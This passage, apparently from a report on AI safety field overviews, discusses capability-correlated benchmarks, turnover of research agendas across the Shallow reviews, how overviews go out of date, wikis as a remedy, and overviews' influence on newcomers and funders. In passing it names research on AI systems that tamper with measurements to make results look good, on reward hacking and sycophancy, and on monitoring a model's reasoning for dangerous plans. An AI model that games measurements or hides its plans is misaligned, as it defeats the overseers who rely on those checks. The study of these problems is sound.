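Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better). Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first part.

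This example shows why the test is better at judging benchmarks than research topics, since calibration would fail with one measure and pass with the other. Similarly, researchers can use QuALITY to study whether a person who hasn't read a long text can get the right answer by questioning a model that has. They can keep the model fixed and measure how often the person succeeds, so a correlation between different models' scores is weak evidence of whether the research is useful. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to stop following such good practices once a benchmark becomes popular. Google DeepMind, for instance, reported a set of questions as a safety measure although its creators had included it only as a comparison for their real test of bias.

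The test also can't assess much of the field. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and the detection of hidden functions in models because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. Agent foundations would be even harder to test. They also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. One that gave models random scores would usually have a low correlation too.

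Correlations can also change as models improve. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's forum post about the study, notes that TruthfulQA seemed to correlate less with capability among earlier models, and predicts a similar change for sycophancy. If that happened, work on sycophancy would stop counting as safety research under the proposed definition. This may be reasonable for choosing what to work on next, since a problem that larger models solve by themselves needs less attention, but it would make an annual list confusing, because similar papers could qualify one year and not the next.

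A reader of the post argued that correlation was the wrong quantity to emphasise. If every model scores between 50% and 51%, the scores could correlate perfectly with capability and still leave a company with no meaningful difference to advertise. The reader suggested also reporting how much scores vary between models, or measuring only how much they rise with capability.

The 2024 Shallow review lists the study among discussions of evaluation. However, neither that edition nor the next adopted the study's test, and both kept post-training and scalable oversight.

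### Work that public overviews miss

A scope rule can include work that compilers can't find. All three Shallow reviews rely mainly on public information, and the later two warn that their picture is off by an unknown amount. For example, the 2023 edition mentions that Apollo Research had an unpublished interpretability agenda. The 2025 edition found no public alignment agenda for OpenAI, though it lists several of the company's safety teams and 13 outputs. Counting publications therefore probably understates how much safety research companies do, by an amount outsiders can't determine.

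Arb Research concentrated on papers and blog posts and mostly left out the private Google Docs and Discord discussions where researchers also share ideas. A newcomer who reads only public work may spend weeks on an idea that others have already privately rejected.

Work in Chinese is another gap. The 2025 review's section on China is mostly about companies and how good their models are, with one sentence noting that academic safety research there is growing. The compilers include some research from China and name Peking University among the funders of work on weapons tests. But their search terms were in English, so they would probably miss a paper or report published only in Chinese, and ETO's counts have the same weakness.

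Overviews have the most difficulty including work that nobody can yet write up. The 2024 compilers acknowledged that listing agendas excludes exploratory research without a manifesto. In 2025 they tried to include early ideas but concluded that they had mostly captured problems someone could already write a paper on. Such a selection favours evaluations, where a researcher can publish a new test within months, over attempts to work out what the right question is.

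Compilers can at least record that such work exists. The 2025 edition names three organisations, including Conjecture, that were active but had no public technical safety output known to the compilers. A reader of the 2023 edition suggested encouraging researchers to write agendas of one to five pages and collecting them, so that people could describe an idea before they had results.

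## How quickly overviews go out of date, and wikis and living documents as a remedy

In 2007, the physician Kaveh Shojania and his colleagues measured how quickly medical reviews go out of date. They took 100 systematic reviews of treatments, published from 1995 to 2005, and looked for later evidence that called for an update. They counted a quantitative signal that a review needed updating if new trials changed the statistical significance of a main result or changed the size of the effect by at least 50%. Qualitative signals included later research that revealed a new harm.

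Of the 100 reviews, 57 showed a signal that they needed updating. The median review lasted 5.5 years, but 23% needed updating within two years and 15% within one. For 7%, the signal came before publication, because reviewers finish searching the literature long before their work appears in print.

These figures fit a fairly constant risk of going out of date. If half of all reviews last h years, the share that lasts t years is

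S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h).

With h = 5.5, 22% of reviews would be out of date after two years, close to the 23% that Shojania's team found.

In 2014, Julian Elliott and other researchers proposed living systematic reviews, in which a team keeps searching for new studies, often every month, and adds what it finds. They later recommended this only for questions that matter to a decision, where the evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely. Several groups used the method for COVID-19 treatments. A living review needs a standing team, so reviewers need to plan when to stop.

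Nobody seems to have repeated Shojania's study for AI safety. It would be harder, because most overviews of the field are narrative and contain no pooled result that a new experiment could overturn. A cruder measure is whether the entries in one edition of the annual lists of research agendas still appear in the next.

### Agenda turnover from 2023 to 2025

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 edition, lists 49 agendas in its four main branches. This count excludes a fifth branch for organisations with several lines of work. The table shows what happened to those 49 agendas in the next two editions. The matches are based on the entries' names and summaries, so another reader might match a few differently.

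| Fate of the 49 agendas from 2023 | In 2024 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Same or nearly the same heading | 28 | 12 |
| New name, or part of another entry | 12 | 15 |
| No clear successor among the active agendas | 9 | 22 |

Of the 49 agendas, 40 (82%) were still traceable after one year and 27 (55%) after two. If agendas disappeared at a constant rate, the one-year figure would imply a half-life of about 3.4 years and the two-year figure about 2.3 years.

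Several of the nine agendas that disappeared in the first year were small. The 2023 edition estimates the staff of five of them, at no more than four full-time equivalents each. One was a single researcher's work on performative prediction, the problem that an AI system's predictions can influence the events it predicts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists another of the nine, experiments on how language models interact, in its graveyard.

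Some of the mergers were predictable. In 2023, Gavin listed Open Agency Architecture and "provably safe systems" separately but hoped they would merge. Both are plans to let an AI system act only when someone can verify that its actions are safe. By 2024, they shared an entry called "guaranteed safe AI". A reader also suggested merging the 2023 edition's two entries on activation engineering, and the next edition had only one.

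The loss was larger in the second year partly because the compilers changed how they sorted research. Nine of the 22 agendas without a clear successor in 2025 had an organisation's name in their 2023 heading, such as Leap, a start-up that sold interpretability tools. In 2025, Arb Research grouped work more by type of solution, so an organisation could lose its entry without stopping its research. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk lost its heading, but the 2025 edition still mentions it under character training and has an entry close to its earlier agenda, on game theory for multiple AI systems.

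A heading can also stay the same while the work under it changes. "Mechanistic anomaly detection" appears in both 2023 and 2024, but the two entries have no researchers in common. The 2023 entry describes work at Redwood Research on AI systems that tamper with measurements to make results look good, while the 2024 entry describes a broader attempt to learn what a model's normal functioning looks like and flag anything else. By contrast, the heading for Steven Byrnes's agenda changed from "social-instinct AGI" in 2024 to "brainlike-AGI safety" in 2025, but the summary stayed almost the same.

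In the 2024 edition, 11 of the 47 headings (23%) in the comparable branches had no counterpart in 2023, including weak-to-strong generalisation, which means using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Someone still relying on the 2023 list a year later would have missed these, and 18% of the agendas on their list had no clear active successor. A new heading could also cover existing research. Sparse autoencoders, for example, got their own entry in 2024, but the 2023 edition had already cited work on them under interpretability.

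### Did everything change in five years?

Gavin wrote in 2023 that the active research agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. He added in a footnote that this doesn't hold for very broad categories such as ontology identification, the study of how AI systems represent the world and how to get them to tell people what they know. He also suspected that a couple of the 2023 agendas would still be around in 2028.

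He gave no list from 2018 to compare with, and "completely" seems too strong. Vanessa Kosoy published her learning-theoretic agenda in 2018, and it appears in all three editions. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI were working on reward learning before 2018.

At the half-lives estimated above, between 23% (2.3 years) and 36% (3.4 years) of the 49 agendas from 2023 would still be traceable in 2028, or about 11 to 18 agendas. This forecast is rough because it rests on only two intervals, and a new taxonomy in a later edition could make more agendas seem to disappear.

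Gavin's graveyard also contains ideas that had only been renamed. According to the list, debate "is now called Critiques and ERO", and research on limiting an AI system's side effects had become "power aversion". The graveyard also included two older proposals, for AI systems that only answer questions and for systems that people use as tools, because language models had made them ordinary.

It isn't always clear whether an idea has been renamed or replaced by another idea. A reader was surprised not to find iterated amplification, a proposal to train increasingly capable AI systems with help from earlier ones. Gavin replied that it was in the graveyard under the abbreviation IDA, and that people now mostly used other names, such as recursive reward modelling. Another reader objected that these were different proposals. In recursive reward modelling a person stays involved throughout, while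 iterated amplification needs no person once there is a weak aligned system to start from. If the second reader is right, the graveyard obscured the end of work on iterated amplification by treating recursive reward modelling as its continuation.

### Missing work and false statements

An overview can age by missing new work or by containing statements that are no longer true. It is possible to estimate how much new work it misses. Suppose the total amount of research grows by a fraction g each year. After t years, an overview that was complete when it came out misses

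1 − 1/(1 + g)^t

of everything that exists. The table gives the result for Arb Research's growth estimate of 20% a year and for the 95% average growth in safety papers at three large machine learning conferences.

| Age of the overview | Missing at 20% growth | Missing at 95% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17% | 49% |
| 2 years | 31% | 74% |
| 3 years | 42% | 87% |

An overview misses half the literature after 3.8 years if the literature grows 20% a year, and after about one year if it grows 95% a year. The lower rate is probably closer for the mix of posts and papers in the annual lists.

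An overview that misses half the literature can still be mostly right, because most new papers add to earlier findings without overturning them, and a definition of reward hacking from 2016 is still useful. That may be why a typical medical review can last for more than five years while new trials accumulate. But a single result can reverse a recommendation. In 2024, Bereska and Gavves called scaling up sparse autoencoders critical, and a year later Google DeepMind's researchers gave the method a lower priority.

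An overview's information about people and organisations can go out of date faster than its descriptions of research. In its entry on OpenAI's Superalignment team, the 2023 edition named Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike among four researchers and estimated that the team would get about $100 million worth of computing power. By the next edition, both had left OpenAI, so the old entry was no longer useful for finding someone to contact. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed the team's name in the graveyard but kept an active entry for its goal, automated alignment research. A reader who had followed the news asked whether that was right, since the team had dissolved and its leaders had left. One of the compilers replied that people elsewhere were still pursuing the agenda, and the reader agreed.

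Statements that an agenda has died can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. The 2023 edition first described manual reverse engineering of neural networks as possibly no longer active. A researcher who had recently worked on it reported that it made up three-quarters of the work by one group of trainees, and Gavin changed the entry to "alive and well". Two years later, the entry on reverse engineering listed 33 outputs.

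Something similar happened to research on reading a model's written reasoning to check for dangerous plans. In 2023, it was an Anthropic agenda called "externalised reasoning oversight". The 2024 edition moved it to a list of agendas with no public outputs that year. In 2025, Arb Research listed 17 outputs on much the same idea, now called chain of thought monitoring, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as funders. Debate also returned, with its own heading and six outputs. A student who avoided every topic that the earlier editions listed as inactive or without recent outputs could have missed both of these active areas.

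An overview's sources can also disappear. A reader of the 2024 edition reported that a critique of one agenda no longer opened and that its author seemed to have deleted it. The entry now has "none found" under critiques, so someone reading it today can't tell that a critique once existed.

A reader can guess from an overview's date how much new work it misses, and can search recent years for that work. False statements are harder to deal with, because a reader who doesn't know the topic has no reason to suspect one sentence more than another. Someone who knows more has to go back over the old text, which a wiki is supposed to make easier.

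### Proposals for a living list

Readers of the 2023 and 2024 editions asked for something that would stay current. In a comment on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, one suggested turning the list into a community wiki where researchers could describe their own work. The same reader noted that it would be hard to keep out "illegitimate stuff" when people don't agree on what is legitimate, and suggested that readers could instead vote on researchers' descriptions.

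Another reader of the 2023 edition proposed a document that anyone could comment on. Its maintainers would accept nearly all changes that researchers suggested to their own topics and judge other suggestions case by case. Alternatively, each agenda could have its own document, owned by a researcher, and an overall maintainer would remind owners to update their pages and find a replacement for any who stopped. The second design allows for researchers changing jobs or losing interest, but it still depends on someone to send the reminders.

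A reader of the 2024 edition wanted the list in a public code repository. Researchers could submit changes to their entries, a maintainer would approve them, and the repository would store every earlier version. The reader thought this would work better than having people report errors in the comments, as the compilers had invited them to do. Arb Research has since published its 2025 data and code in a repository, so anyone can copy the list and maintain their own version.

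Letting researchers control their own entries would make facts such as names and team sizes more accurate. In 2024, for instance, Alex Altair gave the compilers corrections that few outsiders could have made. He said that he now called his project Dovetail, that it had averaged two full-time workers rather than one to ten, and that it was meant for an easier version of the alignment problem than they had estimated.

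One reader asked the compilers to remove Adam Gleave's critique of guaranteed safe AI because it gave no detailed reasons. They kept it and put the objection in a footnote. If the agenda's supporters had controlled the page, they could have deleted the critique, and readers might never have known about it.

### The record of wikis and living documents

LessWrong, which Lightcone Infrastructure funds largely from donations, has had a wiki since 2009. In a comment on the 2023 edition, someone familiar with the site's plans explained that every user can create and edit tag pages, which collect posts on a topic, and that each page has an edit history and a comment section. The site therefore relies mostly on other users to check edits after they are made. The commenter was less sure how to make general wiki pages visible to readers, who have to find a page before they can correct it.

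Arbital was a more ambitious attempt, which its founders imagined as a successor to Wikipedia. Alexei Andreev led the project, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on alignment. It had features that Wikipedia lacked, such as several explanations of the same idea for readers with different backgrounds. The project ended in 2017, and its pages barely changed for years afterward. In February 2025, the LessWrong team imported them into its own wiki. This made them easier to find and edit but didn't update the text, most of which predates large language models.

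Arbital's pages have still aged better than a list of agendas from 2017 would have, because many of them explain concepts. A page on why an AI system might resist being switched off needs little updating when researchers change jobs. Wikis are probably better suited to explaining concepts than to tracking who is working on what.

AISafety.info answers common questions about the risks of AI. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started it, and donations and grants have supported it. A reader of the 2025 edition listed it among projects that people can join without competing for a place. Writers and volunteers draft the answers in shared documents, where readers can suggest changes and editors decide which to accept. Checking every change makes mistakes less likely, but suggestions can pile up if the editors are short of time. Answers to introductory questions are also easier to maintain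 than an overview of research, because the questions change slowly.

Ji and colleagues decide what to change in their living survey, which has a companion website, alignmentsurvey.com. They first posted the survey at the end of October 2023 and had reached the third version by 3 January 2024. This early pace is weak evidence of whether a living document will be kept up to date in later years. When a survey is new, the team still remembers the literature and hasn't moved on to other projects, and readers are sending corrections.

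The Longterm Wiki shows how much of this work software can do. Its entry for *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* has a summary, five key points, an importance score of 72 out of 100 and a credibility rating of three out of five. It also includes part of a copy of the post and the date the wiki fetched it, 15 March 2026. A saved copy lets readers see what a page contained even if its author later deletes it.

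The credibility rating is less informative because the review inherits it from LessWrong, so any post on the site would get the same score, however careful it was. The entry calls the review "annually updated", but each edition is a separate post, and the entry doesn't mention the 2025 edition, which had been out for three months when the wiki made its copy. A newcomer could therefore mistake the older list for the current one, especially since the copy looks recent.

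The Longterm Wiki now carries a notice that nobody has actively maintained it since May 2026, about two months after it made that copy. Without the notice, a reader might take the scores and dates as signs that someone still maintains it.

### Why upkeep fails

Keeping a list current takes more work than it might seem. Arb Research's compilers spent about two hours on each of some 70 agendas in 2025, or 140 hours, not counting the work of collecting links. If a maintainer instead spent just 20 minutes a month checking each agenda, the total for a year would be

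70 × 12 × 1/3 = 280 hours,

or twice as much. The benefit would be real but modest. At 20% growth, a list is missing 17% of the literature by the time it is a year old, and 1.5% when it is a month old. Someone choosing a research topic for the next three years may not need that improvement, although someone looking for a contact at a particular organisation might.

Maintainers also get less credit than founders, because a new map or review gets attention and comments while small corrections to an old one go unnoticed. LessWrong's editors promoted the 2023 edition and wrote that posts like it "should come out every few months", but the next one came out 13 months later.

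New editions are also easier to fund than upkeep. Gavin wrote the 2023 edition without funding and told a reader he would consider a second review if someone funded it. Small donors and Open Philanthropy then supported the 2024 edition. A funder can pay for an edition as a single project and see the result, but upkeep is a recurring cost with no obvious end, and the people who depend on a page rarely pay for it.

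A list can become harder to maintain once people use it to choose whom to fund or join. The researchers on it then have a reason to make their entries look better, and others have a reason to get onto it, so maintainers have to judge requests as well as collect facts. A reader of the 2023 edition called it "a rare moment of clarity" and expected updates to suffer because the list would now be "subject to optimization pressure".

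Language models could reduce the work of upkeep by checking for broken links, new papers and staff changes. They would be less reliable for deciding whether a new result makes an old claim false, and someone has to check their work, as the invented titles in the 2025 edition show. The Longterm Wiki still needed a maintainer despite its automation, and an automated wiki can still look active after people have stopped reading what it publishes.

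### What dated editions offer

Readers of a dated edition can tell how old its information is. The 2025 Shallow review states that it covers work up to 30 November 2025, so someone reading it in December 2026 knows to look for a year of newer research. On a wiki page, one paragraph may be from last week and the next from 2019. A date at the top usually refers to the latest edit, which may have been only a minor correction.

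Separate editions also preserve the history of the field. Readers can trace what happened to the 49 agendas of 2023 only because the compilers published a new list each year and left the earlier ones online. If they had kept a single page and deleted each agenda as it ended, readers could not easily learn which ideas people had tried and abandoned. A wiki's edit history contains this information in principle, but someone would have to reconstruct the page as it stood on a given day.

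Even dated editions can change. The compilers corrected all three Shallow reviews after publication, not always with a visible note. Anyone who needs to cite an exact claim should save a copy.

Maintainers could combine the advantages of both formats by correcting false statements as soon as readers report them, dating each entry's last full check, and saving a numbered copy once a year for comparison. They could also state in advance when they will stop, or what will happen to the page if their funding ends, as medical researchers do when they plan the end of a living review. For this to work, the 2023 proposal to give each page an owner would also need a rule that automatically marks an entry as out of date if its owner doesn't confirm it within a year.

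## What is known about the influence on newcomers and funders

Keeping an overview up to date is worth the effort only if people use it. A newcomer could use one to learn which kinds of research exist, and a funder could use it to find candidates for grants. Compilers who name a line of work also make it easier to discuss and cite, while work they leave out may become harder to notice. These effects are all plausible, but there is much better evidence that readers like overviews than that overviews change what readers do.

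### What readers and donors report

Larks reviewed AI safety organisations for six years without knowing how many people this helped. Larks wrote in a later forum comment that the reviews got a lot of karma, but so did posts that took much less effort. When someone asked whether donors had benefited from the reviews or made specific decisions because of them, Larks answered that some had, but that he sometimes heard about it years later and generally without figures. The highlight for him was that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had mentioned the reviews, though Larks learned of this only long afterwards and knew of nothing that Suleyman did as a result.

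Even a donor who credits a review may overestimate its effect. Someone who gave to the Long-Term Future Fund after reading the 2021 review might have given anyway, since the organisations in the review already favoured it.

People have also paid for overviews, which is a stronger sign that they value them than karma is. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* (Leech, 2024), a request for donations on the funding site Manifund, Gavin Leech offered a basic update of the 2023 edition for $8,000 and more thorough versions for up to $17,000. He wanted to help new researchers see their options and show funders what others had already funded. Neel Nanda paid towards the basic version. He thought such lists helped newcomers mainly by collecting the areas worth considering and the key links, and Leech had convinced him that the first edition got enough traffic to justify an update. But Nanda was already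 an established researcher, so he was predicting what would help others.

Leech also wrote that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours used the 2023 edition as a standard introductory resource, though he made the claim while asking for money. If he was right, many newcomers have probably seen the list, but they may not have acted on it. In his final report to donors, Leech judged the 2024 edition by its karma, which was lower than the year before, and by readers' comments. He gave no figures on who had used it or for what.

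A reader of the 2025 edition of Arb Research's review commented that it "every year helps me understand the layout of the field". GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists later posts that link to the review, including two entries from a self-study journal in February 2026. These suggest that at least a few learners use the review. But people who found it useless had little reason to comment, so the comments can't show what share of readers it helped.

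One reader of *Map of AI Safety v2* didn't know whether the map was useful, but said that a donation guide elsewhere on AISafety.com had led them to make a small donation. This is only one person, but it makes sense that a page recommending where to give would affect donations more than a map with hundreds of entries.

### What funders' documents show

Large funders sometimes publish the topics they want to support, along with their reasons and sources. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) said it expected to spend about $40 million over five months. It listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites. It consulted its technical advisers when choosing the areas and warned that the list was biased towards topics its grant evaluators already knew.

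The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), cites many individual papers and posts but none of the broad surveys or annual reviews. The only work it calls a literature review is Lilian Weng's on reward hacking. This is only weak evidence that the funder made little use of overviews, because a grant evaluator who found a paper through the Shallow review would naturally cite the paper and not the list.

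According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which advertises a fellowship with Coefficient Giving's technical team, writing part of a future call for proposals usually involves a long literature review and gathering opinions from many outsiders. A good overview could shorten that review, but it would be one source among many. The team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, so even a small influence on its choices could matter more than a large influence on small donors. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which had a deadline in January 2026, was for work on AI governance, so it can't show whether overviews affected later technical priorities.

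In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tells applicants to its Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, to "feel free to look at others' lists and overviews" for ideas. Its examples are lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, each of which gives one organisation's view. The fund's own list deliberately concentrates on areas that the fund thought the AI safety community underrated, according to the list's introduction on LessWrong.

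| | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | The Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $40 million planned | Over £27 million awarded in the first round |
| Arrangement | 21 research areas in five groups | Questions for each academic discipline |
| Basis for the choice | Technical advisers and evaluators' knowledge | Areas the funder thought underrated, with advice from experts |
| Overviews mentioned | One literature review, on reward hacking | Lists by three organisations |

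A funder needs some idea of how much attention an area gets before deciding that it is underrated. An overview or conversations with researchers could supply this, but the fund doesn't say which it used.

These calls are also overviews. Open Philanthropy called its guide an "opinionated overview" on the Alignment Forum and hoped it would help technical people starting alignment research. Unlike the compilers of a survey, the funder could pay people to follow its suggestions. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for the Alignment Project's first round, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants. The list of topics may have given some applicants new ideas, but these figures don't show how many would have responded to the list without the money.

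The Shallow review is the one documented case of a project coming to a large funder's attention through a published recommendation. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy wrote on Leech's funding page that the organisation had learned of the funding request from a forum post by Austin Chen of Manifund. By then, Leech had raised about $10,000. Open Philanthropy decided to add $5,000, and Putz called the review a valuable reference, especially for newcomers.

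### When funders pay for a map of their own field

Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records a $5,000 grant for the 2024 edition of the review. Open Philanthropy also funded the 2025 edition and many of the agendas it covers. The 2025 edition lists Open Philanthropy's call for proposals among the outputs in its red-teaming entry.

Funding and field maps could reinforce each other. When a funder supports an agenda, its researchers publish more, and compilers have more to list. Newcomers then see a busy area and apply to the same funder to work on it. This could happen even if compilers favour no agenda, because they can list only existing work, and funding makes research more likely to be done.

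Other people in the field also have more than one role. Nanda has helped pay for the review, which includes his own research. On Manifund, a past leader of the review who now distributes money to projects has agreed to fund a new edition in full. He declared the conflict of interest and wrote that neither he nor Arb would receive any of the money. The Alignment Project has a similar connection to the lists it recommends. Anthropic is one of its backers, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and UK AISI names Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, among the expert advisers.

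Funders have changed the Shallow review in at least one way. Leech dropped a proposed polished report for policymakers after comments from funders, and put the surplus towards the 2025 edition. This affected who the review was for rather than which agendas it included. Open Philanthropy made its 2024 grant from its budget for building the field's capacity, not the one for technical research, so the people choosing technical grants are less likely to have been trying to influence the list.

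Someone could check for bias by using the unfunded 2023 edition as a baseline. They could divide an independent list of organisations into Open Philanthropy's grantees and others, and see what share of each group appears in each edition. If coverage of grantees rose much more than coverage of the others once the funder began paying, that would be a reason for concern but not proof of bias, because the grantees might also have published more.

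### Do overviews crowd people into visible agendas?

If newcomers choose a research agenda from a list, they may crowd into the ones that get the most space. Interpretability is the most likely example, since it has many papers, well-known researchers and a large section in most overviews.

The best available survey is AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which reports the opinions of about 125 alignment researchers, most of them under 30. Respondents rated evaluations and interpretability the most promising directions and theoretical work the least. They thought current research covered the range of plausible approaches poorly.

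An overview can shape later research, as when Berg and colleagues took their survey categories from the 2023 Shallow review. They acknowledge that respondents could rate only the directions on the list. A promising idea missing from the list would have had no score, and a funder reading the results might not realise that it had been left out.

But the survey is poor evidence that the review caused the preferences. The review came out in November 2023, and Berg and colleagues published their results in May 2024. About 40% of respondents had been involved in the field for at least two years, so they had joined well before the review. The survey data are public, so someone could compare these respondents with newer ones. If the two groups like interpretability equally, the 2023 review is unlikely to be the main reason for its popularity, although earlier overviews could have contributed.

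Respondents were also good at predicting how other researchers would rate each direction. Overviews might help create this shared knowledge, but people can also get it from colleagues, conferences and job advertisements.

Funding may affect these perceptions too. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the longer version of the results, reports that about 250 members of the effective altruism community predicted how promising others in the community would find various causes. They expected an average rating of 4.43 out of 5 for AI risk, but the actual average was 3.84. Their predictions matched the distribution of funding better than they matched the community's opinions. AE Studio suggests that members had mistaken the priorities of funders such as Open Philanthropy for those of the community. Newcomers could make the same mistake about research agendas even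 if they never read an overview.

There are several other explanations for the popularity of interpretability:

- **Mentors.** MATS organises its research streams around mentors' agendas, as MATS's *Summer 2025* explains, so a newcomer can join only the agendas that have a mentor.
- **Jobs and grants.** Seven of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call were about making models more transparent.
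- **Ease of making progress.** Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because they can make quick, measurable and prestigious progress in them. AE Studio promotes neglected approaches, so it has an interest in this explanation, and the survey didn't test it.
- **Expert opinion.** In interviews with 17 people for *What should AI safety be trying to achieve?*, mechanistic interpretability was among the directions that excited respondents most. A newcomer might simply follow their advice.

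Crowding is hard to measure, particularly because some agendas are easier to make progress on than others. Annual lists favour work that is ready to write up, so an agenda that produces papers quickly will have a long entry, and it will probably also attract many newcomers. The fastest-growing agendas would therefore have the longest entries even if no newcomer had read the list.

Sometimes people write an overview because an area has already become popular. For example, Manifund supported a literature review of singular learning theory after what it called "an explosion of interest" in the subject. Someone who later saw both a review and many new researchers might wrongly conclude that the review had attracted them.

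The shortage of places makes mentors especially important. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 round of MATS, which had about 120 places and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). If 30 of those places were in interpretability and an overview raised the share of applicants who wanted one from 20% to 40%, applications for those places would rise from 440 to 880, but the programme would still train 30 people. In the short term, the overview would mostly produce more rejections. It could enlarge the agenda later if MATS recruited more interpretability mentors in response.

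Surveys of people who completed the programme don't settle the question. When MATS asked alumni how it had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. This suggests that mentors matter, but MATS asked only about the programme, so alumni had no reason to mention an overview. An earlier survey, answered by 72 alumni (46%) of the first four rounds, also concentrated on careers. MATS found that 78% of respondents were working on alignment or control, which doesn't show why they had picked their topics. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* examines what prevents people from becoming safety researchers, which is also a different question.

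Overviews could reduce crowding by showing funders which areas are already busy. In its call, Open Philanthropy described sparse autoencoders as the most widely studied way to find the features that a model represents, and asked for alternatives. It explained in the guide that it wanted to avoid "an overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape". It also set a high bar for three topics. One, entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, had not made clear progress. Open Philanthropy thought the other two, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and more transparent model designs, had more intellectual appeal than their tractability justified. If so, intellectual appeal can draw people to a topic whether or not it is prominent in overviews.

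The evidence doesn't support a confident claim that overviews cause crowding. They may influence which topics newcomers consider first, but mentors and funders have more control over which topics people can work on.

### A study that could separate the causes

A large training programme could run an experiment. It would give all applicants a short overview of about 20 agendas and ask which they would most like to work on. For each applicant, it would randomly decide three things:

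1. whether interpretability appears near the top of the overview or near the bottom;
2. whether the entries show how many mentors and jobs each agenda has;
3. whether the interpretability entry includes a small starter project.

Because the three decisions are independent, researchers could use all the applicants to estimate the effect of each one. They could also see whether prominence still matters when applicants know how many places are available. After recording the first answer, the programme could show everyone the complete information, so nobody would apply without it.

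The experiment would need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a share p₁ to a share p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If prominence raised the share choosing interpretability from 20% to 25%, this would be

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090,

or 2,180 in both groups together. The 2,200 applicants to MATS would be just enough. If only half of them read the overview, the difference would shrink to 2.5 percentage points and the study would need almost four times as many people.

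A first answer on a form may not last, so the researchers should ask again later and check what people are working on. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports one such follow-up, in which 51% of interviewees said five to six months later that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. A randomised study could compare people who had seen different versions of the overview, without relying on them to know what had influenced them.

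Existing records could answer a narrower question. Leech thought that the 2024 review's search of conferences had found academic work that LessWrong readers underappreciated. Someone could match those papers with similar ones that the review left out, then compare how often LessWrong posts linked to each group before and after publication. If links to the listed papers rose from 10 to 30 and links to the others rose from 10 to 18, the estimated effect of the listing would be

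(30 − 10) − (18 − 10) = 12 links.

The estimate would be too high if the compilers had picked papers that were about to become popular anyway. Papers left out by accident would make a better comparison group, but there may be too few of them.

There are too few large funders for a similar experiment on grants. Grantmakers could instead record where they first heard of each applicant and whether an overview changed their assessment. They would need to do this when they decide, because years later they may remember only that a review was helpful, as some of Larks's donors did.
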